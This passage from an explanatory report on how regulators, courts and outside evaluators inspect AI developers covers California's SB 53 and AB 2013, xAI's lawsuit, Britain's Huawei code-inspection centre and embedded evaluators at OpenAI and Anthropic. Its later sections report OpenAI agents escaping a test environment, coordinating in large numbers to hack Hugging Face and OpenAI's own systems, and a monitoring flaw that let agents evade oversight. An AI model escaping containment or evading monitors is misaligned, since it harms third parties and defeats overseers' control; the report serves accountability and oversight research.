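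The main weakness is that the threat of a fine deters a company from answering falsely only if someone might discover the falsehood. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Mondaq expects evaluations to follow the requests for information, and only then will the office learn whether those 40 people and their outside experts can test a leading developer's model well enough to contradict the company's answers.

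### Redactions under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do if it could, how they protect unreleased weights, and who inside the company oversees this work. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

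Some information goes only to the state. The largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not give citizens access to these reports.

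SB 53 doesn't require developers to describe their training procedures or datasets, so compliance reveals few secrets about their methods. A developer may redact the documents it publishes, but only as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

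Suppose a developer's framework lists 40 questions for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company could black out the questions and note in their place that publishing these test questions might help an attacker. Readers would know what kind of material was missing and could object if the reason seemed weak. If the attorney general later investigated, the company would need to have the original text.

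Nobody checks the redactions before publication, however, and the full text stays with the company. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with billions in revenue therefore takes a small financial risk if it redacts an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, and the law gives members of the public who doubt that claim no right to have a judge review it.

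Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Until now, outside audits of leading developers have rested on voluntary agreements. An auditor with access to the unredacted framework could report whether the redacted passages match their descriptions without publishing the passages themselves. The law's value will depend heavily on how much auditors see and who pays them.

### xAI's suit against the training-data law

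California's AB 2013 also took effect in January 2026. It has no threshold for computation or revenue, so it covers many more companies than SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites, according to the court's description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

The summary has to address twelve topics:

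- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
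- when it collected the data and when it first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

A rival would learn little from most of the answers, which are dates, rough numbers, or a yes or no. It could learn more from answers about where the data came from and how it was cleaned. For example, if a developer named a little-known archive of engineering manuals, competitors could try to license it too.

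xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* lists its three claims. The first is that the state is taking xAI's property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The second is that the state is compelling the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The third is that the law is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

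California's best answer to the first claim is the statute's wording, which requires a developer to post only a high-level summary of its data. The developer can describe how it cleaned the data without publishing the code. To win, xAI would have to identify a particular secret that even such a summary would reveal. Showing that datasets can be trade secrets in general would not be enough.

The dispute over speech depends on what kind of statement the law compels. American courts usually let a government require businesses to state plain facts about their products, as long as the requirement serves a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. They are much stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Musk's social network X against another California law because it would have made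 X publish its views on contested categories such as hate speech. The number and age of a company's datasets look more like plain facts. In a brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products (described in the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*).

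xAI's vagueness claim is in tension with its property claim. If "high-level" lets a company stay general, the summary will reveal few secrets, but the company can complain that it doesn't know how general it may be. A more precise law would remove that complaint but might force xAI to disclose more of what it wants to hide.

Supporters of the law also dispute that the data are xAI's secret. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's page on the case, objects that xAI obtained personal data and copyrighted works from other people and now claims them as its proprietary information. This objection has moral force but doesn't settle the legal question, because a selection of public material can be a trade secret if the selection itself is valuable and not generally known.

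In the latest ruling, on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out. AI Law Wiki therefore goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). CAIDP expected the appeals court's opinion before the end of 2026.

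### When a regulator takes a secret

The main precedent on property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. It had spent more than $23 million producing the data. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of the data and use it when judging competitors' products, which Monsanto claimed was a taking of its property.

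The court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Its value lies in the owner's right to exclude others, and publication destroys that right. Whether the government had to pay depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, which varied with the date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could the agency's use or publication be a taking? |
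|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to keep marked trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The law announced in advance how the agency could use and publish the data | No |

For the last period, the court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. A regulator could therefore receive a secret without the government owing compensation, but the government has to pay if it promises confidentiality and then breaks the promise. On this logic, a California official who obtained a redacted passage and kept it confidential would not be taking the developer's property.

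AB 2013 only partly fits the table. California never promised xAI secrecy, and the governor signed the law in September 2024, so xAI knew the rules when it released its later models, much as Monsanto did after 1978. But the law also covers systems released since January 2022, and xAI launched its first chatbot in 2023. For data it used before September 2024, xAI can say it had no warning.

Later decisions also give xAI an argument. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand to the state and let the state publish them. The companies had received nothing special in return. In *Horne*, a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court explained that the right to sell an ordinary product is not a favour for which the government may demand property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.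 A great deal could therefore depend on whether judges see a chatbot as an ordinary product or a dangerous one. California grants no licence to sell chatbots, which helps xAI, but evidence that AI systems can do serious harm helps the state.

Even a successful claim would not necessarily stop publication. In *Monsanto* the court refused to block the law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards, and courts still generally follow that rule. The rule works less well for secrets than for land, because an owner can get land back but no court can make competitors forget a data recipe. Estimating what the recipe was worth would also require more evidence about it.

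### Secrets in California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that July, in which the company's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

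According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and of unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The state alleges that OpenAI itself reported to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

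The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a further charge that a lack of transparency at OpenAI has hidden the full extent of its violations. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but nobody is known to have been hurt in the July attack. Other parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident might still cover some of the events.

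The state will probably want the agents' activity logs, the design of the test environment, warnings from staff and records of what OpenAI's monitors detected. Little of this would help a rival. The state may also want to know whether something in the training made the agents more likely to break rules. That inquiry would come close to the methods OpenAI keeps secret.

California law gives OpenAI a privilege to withhold a trade secret, unless withholding it would help conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. In court, OpenAI would first have to show that the information is a trade secret. The state would then have to show that it needs the information to prove a material part of its case. If the state showed this, OpenAI would have to explain why a protective order would not be enough.

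A protective order might allow only the state's lawyers and a few outside experts to see the training records. They would read the records on a computer with no internet connection and promise not to work for a rival for some period. The judge could examine disputed passages in private or appoint a neutral expert to do so. Lawyers use similar arrangements when technology companies sue each other over source code.

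Evidence that the two sides exchange does not automatically become public, but the public normally has a right to see what they file with the court to support their arguments. A California judge can seal such a document only after finding that an interest overrides that right, that there is a substantial probability of harm without sealing, and that no less restrictive measure would prevent the harm. The seal must also be no wider than necessary, so the judge could seal three paragraphs on reward settings but not the forty pages on how the agents escaped.

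A court can test a company's claims more thoroughly than a regulator that reads a form. Witnesses testify under oath, the other side cross-examines them, and its experts can compare what an executive said with the logs. But a trial may take years and usually begins after something has gone wrong. It can also make companies less willing to volunteer information, since the number of incidents OpenAI reported to the attorney general now appears in the case against it.

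### Leaks from regulators and false claims of secrecy

Developers have good reason to worry about whether regulators can protect their secrets. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed confidential documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice, which Bonta runs and which enforces SB 53, accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits.

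Such cases are a stronger argument against large archives of secrets than against inspection itself. Suppose a regulator's copy of a training recipe has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, and a leak would shorten the developer's lead by nine months. The expected loss is then between five and six days of lead a year. The same recipe is already at risk from hackers inside the developer's network and from every employee who leaves for a competitor. However, a regulator that keeps copies from ten developers gives a thief a chance to steal all ten recipes at once. The average is also a poor measure of the harm from leaking a method that would let a criminal group build something dangerous.

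Regulators can reduce the danger of exposing trade secrets by collecting less information. The AI Act's rules on strict necessity and deletion help, and SB 53 lets the developer keep the full text. For the most valuable secrets, an inspector can read the documents at the developer's offices and leave with only conclusions. But the developer then controls the room and the computers, so it might show the inspector an edited version.

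Firms can also abuse confidentiality by calling everything a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secret claims among the obstacles to enforcing the AI Act. xAI's suit shows how broad such claims can be, since the company treats both its datasets and the way it uses them as secret. CAIDP says Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the California law that xAI is challenging, which makes it harder to believe that publishing any summary of training data would be ruinous.

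The EU has a stronger remedy than California. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, its implementing regulation lets it require a company to explain why each document or passage it calls secret should be protected, provide a redacted copy, and briefly describe every deletion. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company at least a week to object. A company that marks every page secret therefore makes a lot of work for itself and may lose protection for the pages that matter. Under California's SB 53, a one-line justification may go unchallenged for five years, after which the developer can destroy the original.

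Neither remedy applies to a company that answers vaguely instead of claiming secrecy. A developer that writes that its data came from "publicly available sources" has redacted nothing, so it has no deletion to justify. The AI Office can respond with a more precise question under Article 91, but a Californian who reads the same sentence on a developer's website cannot, and depends on the attorney general also finding it too vague.

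## Huawei's source code and the British evaluation centre

Britain began inspecting Huawei's secret source code in 2010, well before the European Commission gained its recent power to demand an AI developer's source code. Huawei is a Chinese company that makes phone and broadband network equipment. British officials worried about its ties to the Chinese state, but British operators wanted its products. As Fortune (2019) recounts, Huawei agreed to set up a laboratory staffed by its own employees, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). It opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

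### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and agreed a yearly budget with its managers, but the British state decided who could work there. Every employee needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The checks usually took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they passed. Three recruits failed in 2017 and had to leave. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to inspect each year.

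In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) includes its rules. The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Two more Huawei executives, the centre's director, government officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone were also members. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

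The government also paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's money, hiring, work plan or reports. They found only minor faults. In the year covered by the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did.

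The centre normally sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei until British networks were protected, as it did in 2019. Staff could do their core work only inside the secure building. The Board published annual reports that described the kinds of flaws and how common they were but included almost none of the code. Board members had to keep everything else confidential.

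### What the inspectors found

The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the Board could offer only "limited assurance", because the inspectors could not trace the code they read to the equipment in use and because Huawei relied on old software that would soon lose its normal support.

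| Year inspected | Product evaluations | Link between inspected code and finished program | Board's conclusion the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Shown for 1 of 4 trial products | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other trial products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Shown for 8 builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Shown for 8 builds, as planned | Progress on single problems, no overall improvement in quality |

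The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) has the most detail on the quality of Huawei's software. The centre, which had 38 staff by then, compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. To fix a newly discovered flaw, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy instead of just one. The newer version had only 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

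The inspectors also looked for functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, which attackers often exploit to take over a machine. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to memory-copying functions used unsafe versions, as did 22 per cent of calls to text-copying functions. In some places programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe function. Anyone reading the source code would see the approved name, but the inspectors counted calls in the finished program, where the unsafe function was still visible. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

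In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components, so the count is a poor measure of whether Huawei's code was getting worse. The 2019 findings included critical flaws in broadband equipment, which forced operators to take extraordinary precautions. In repairing the flaws, Huawei added a command that could switch off other protections.

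In 2018, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it wrote software. The HCSEC Oversight Board considered this no more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. But the inspectors kept finding new problems of the same kind.

### Reading code without knowing what runs

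Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which contains the machine instructions that the equipment runs and is much harder to read. The whole process of turning source code into a finished program is called a build.

The inspectors in Banbury received source code, while operators received binaries that Huawei had built in China. To connect the two, the centre had to:

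1. obtain all the source code, with the tools and settings that Huawei had used;
2. build the program again in Banbury;
3. compare the result with the binary in the operators' equipment.

If the binaries match, the inspectors have good evidence that the equipment runs the code they read. If the binaries differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a date that the compiler inserted, or it may be a function that was missing from the inspected code. The inspectors cannot tell which until they have explained every difference.

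A reproducible build avoids this problem because anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets an identical binary. The centre accepted a slightly weaker standard called binary equivalence, which allows differences that the inspectors can easily explain.

The centre first tried to match the programs to their source code in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only part of the code, covering the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all of it, and by the end of 2017 it had redelivered the code for every product. Each new package contained more code than the old one, so the inspectors had been reviewing incomplete code for years.

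Even with the full code, the centre's builds usually failed to match Huawei's. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre rebuilt one trial product, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks couldn't use. By early 2019 the centre and the NCSC had concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

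The eight matches in 2019 were progress, but Huawei had achieved them through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that the company could keep this up. Each match also applied to only one version of a product. That year Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one separately.

Inspectors cannot verify equipment by reading source code unless they can match that code to the software the equipment runs. Huawei showed the inspectors some code, and they had to take its word that the equipment ran the same code. This undermines Huawei's (2019) claim that the Board's 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors, or hidden ways into its equipment. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found. It could not rule out a backdoor in code that the inspectors might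 never have seen.

A reproducible build doesn't prove that a program is safe, since a badly written program can be reproducible. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If Huawei and the inspectors used the same corrupted compiler, their binaries would match and both would contain the backdoor.

### The same gap in an AI audit

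An auditor who tests an AI model on the developer's premises has the same problem if nothing shows that it is the model customers use. After the audit, the developer might train the model further, replace it with a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, or change the filters around it. The test results might then no longer apply, even if the developer did not mean to deceive anyone.

Something similar happened in public in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta had mentioned the difference in its announcement, though many readers missed it, and a developer may not tell an auditor about such a difference at all.

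The AI auditor's task is easier in one respect, because a model's weights are files. The auditor can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the tested files and compare it with the fingerprint of those in use. But somebody has to report honestly which files the developer's computers have loaded, unless the computers' hardware can provide proof, as a secure enclave does by fingerprinting the software it runs.

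An auditor would find it harder to check that a developer's training records describe how the weights were made. The closest equivalent of rebuilding Huawei's program would be to repeat the training run, which could take months and be very expensive. Even then, the new weights would usually differ slightly from the originals because of small differences in the order in which the chips do their arithmetic.

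### What the centre achieved

Because of the centre, British operators knew a great deal about the faults in their equipment, and the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair. For example, many circuit boards ran an old operating system in which a flaw in one process could expose all the others. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and a further 35 per cent by the end of 2020. Another 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life.

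The Board's reports from 2018 to 2021 describe no leak of Huawei's code or designs through the centre. Huawei's executives had a chance to object, since the Board agreed each report unanimously. In 2018 Huawei's headquarters also approved the centre's new building as suitable for holding all of Huawei's source code, which suggests that it was satisfied with the protection. But a leak could still have gone undetected, because Ernst & Young's audits did not cover physical access to the centre or access to its computers, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

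Huawei's code was also at risk outside Banbury. In 2014 Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network and obtained source code for some of its products.

Openness hurt Huawei's reputation. In 2019 its chairman, Guo Ping, told reporters that Huawei was the only major supplier that let a British watchdog test its source code, and he urged competitors to do the same, according to the South China Morning Post. The Board compared Huawei with good industry practice but published no equivalent figures for rival suppliers, so readers couldn't tell whether Huawei's software was unusually bad or inspectors had just examined it more closely. The first AI developer to accept thorough public inspection could suffer the same harm, which is a reason to inspect all the leading developers together.

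### Why Britain excluded Huawei in 2020

In January 2020 the British government allowed operators to keep using Huawei equipment within limits, partly because the centre would continue to inspect it. In July the government reversed that decision and ordered operators to remove the equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

The NCSC attributed its change of advice to new American sanctions. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. In May 2020 it also began requiring suppliers to get a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used controlled American technology, as nearly all advanced chipmakers did.

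The sanctions also applied to the Banbury centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. They could have stopped Huawei from sending the centre the products, designs and binaries it needed. Moving the centre into a separate company that November solved this problem, although Huawei still owned it indirectly.

The equipment was a bigger problem. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or make its own without American tools. The NCSC thought the second option would normally take decades. New equipment made in a hurry with untested tools would probably have more faults, and the inspectors would have to examine the tools as well. The centre was already struggling to recruit qualified staff. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

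Politics probably mattered too. The US government had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and some of the governing party's own MPs wanted the same. But the NCSC's argument shows a limit of inspection that would apply even without that pressure. The centre had learned about the products it examined over years of inspection, and much of that knowledge would lose its value once Huawei changed how it made them. The inspectors also could not know what the Chinese government might later order Huawei to do. For the same reasons, an audit of an AI model gives only weak evidence about the developer's next model, especially if the developer has a new training method or new owners by then.

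The centre also depended on cooperation outside the laboratory. During 2020 a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice of products to inspect, and the Board insisted that no contract should do so. The public reports later stopped, although the centre's work in Banbury continued. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided against publication.

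## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let embedded evaluators examine their work. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. No law required this. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms with them, whereas the British state decided who could inspect Huawei's code in Banbury.

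Earlier outside tests had mostly been shallower. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but someone who can only send questions to a model learns little about how the developer trains or monitors it. Testers also often had little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but it got four. A standard that several evaluation groups have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

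METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, had seen more than most outside evaluators. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chain of thought. In May, Apollo Research (2026), another evaluation group, warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify a developer's claims about keeping control of its models.

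### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on similar risks, investigate what the agents had done. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

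METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out seven questions the investigators could answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had encouraged them. OpenAI had requested the last question and chosen the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and how training had produced the behaviour were out of scope, as was the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could therefore establish much of what had happened, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

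The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way gave little indication of how many other agents were involved. OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data. When they still found the data incomplete, it invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a particular message board. The two sets overlapped, and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts. According to METR, both extra visits led to significant revisions to the report.

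To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from their copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves. The check would catch a careless omission, but not the deliberate removal of an agent's messages along with its transcript. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

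OpenAI had also shut down and encrypted the main model behind the attack, so the investigators couldn't run it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR would also like to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would train a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. The investigators could do none of this. They could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but they couldn't test explanations of why the agents did it.

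OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the length of the transcripts. A hundred short passages are far too few to copy a model's skills by distillation, so OpenAI was probably more worried about what they would reveal about its training methods.

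METR puts a short redaction statement at the top of such reports. In this one, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR included the same kind of statement in its review of the four developers. Readers who trust METR's judgement of what is important can tell roughly what they are missing.

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages were softened. The published findings were still damaging. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate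 from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

An inspector with a legal right of entry would worry less about being invited back. In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) objected that the public knew about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies involved had chosen to disclose them. A victim can notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but can't see what the developer of the agents knows about its cause.

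### The pilot with redactions nobody could mention

METR and Redwood already had researchers inside OpenAI when the company agreed to that investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one person to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters reported that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. An escort accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI computers they used never left the premises.

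The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents escape monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified the repairs. They also assessed the system only as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, but they expected more openness in future evaluations.

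OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details confidential, since an exact description of a flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it. But that reason doesn't justify hiding that they were removed. A note that OpenAI had removed the details of two flaws would be of little use to an attacker, and readers would know why a passage lacked detail.

### Promises in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon also endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

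On 29 September Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document the companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably honour it by letting a friendly consultancy check one narrow safeguard without publishing anything.

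Evaluators tried to fill that gap with minimum conditions of their own. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, they asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But they had little to bargain with. An evaluator who refuses bad terms gets no access, and the company can approach someone less demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms, and that only legal requirements for outside evaluation would change that.

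### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the agreements that followed in November, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who had also worked on the company's response to the attack, says he learned in his final call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

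OpenAI gives a different account. In a post on X quoted by AP (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust unrelated to raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included keeping its commitment to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

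Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. Either way, the dispute makes inspection harder. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who tell them where to look, and an employee at OpenAI now has reason to fear that a helpful answer could count as a leak. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect in their letter. A written rule on what staff may share would let employees speak freely within its limits and give the company something definite to enforce.

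### Negotiations over publication

Both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom, but as recently as 5 October they were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

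Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it didn't seek the right to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract under which an evaluator needed the developer's consent to publish confidential information, a common clause in the technology industry.

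The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if a developer rewards a model during training for finishing tasks quickly, and the model learns to skip safety checks, an evaluator has to describe the reward to explain the fault. The developer may consider that reward a trade secret. The two sides could agree on every principle in the evaluators' letter and still disagree about whether the evaluator can disclose the reward.

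### Anthropic's three tiers

By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced a system with three tiers of evaluators, which Reuters describes.

Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the top tier, where METR was the only organisation, have similar publication rights and are given access like an employee's.

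METR's team of six had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic told its staff that they could share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

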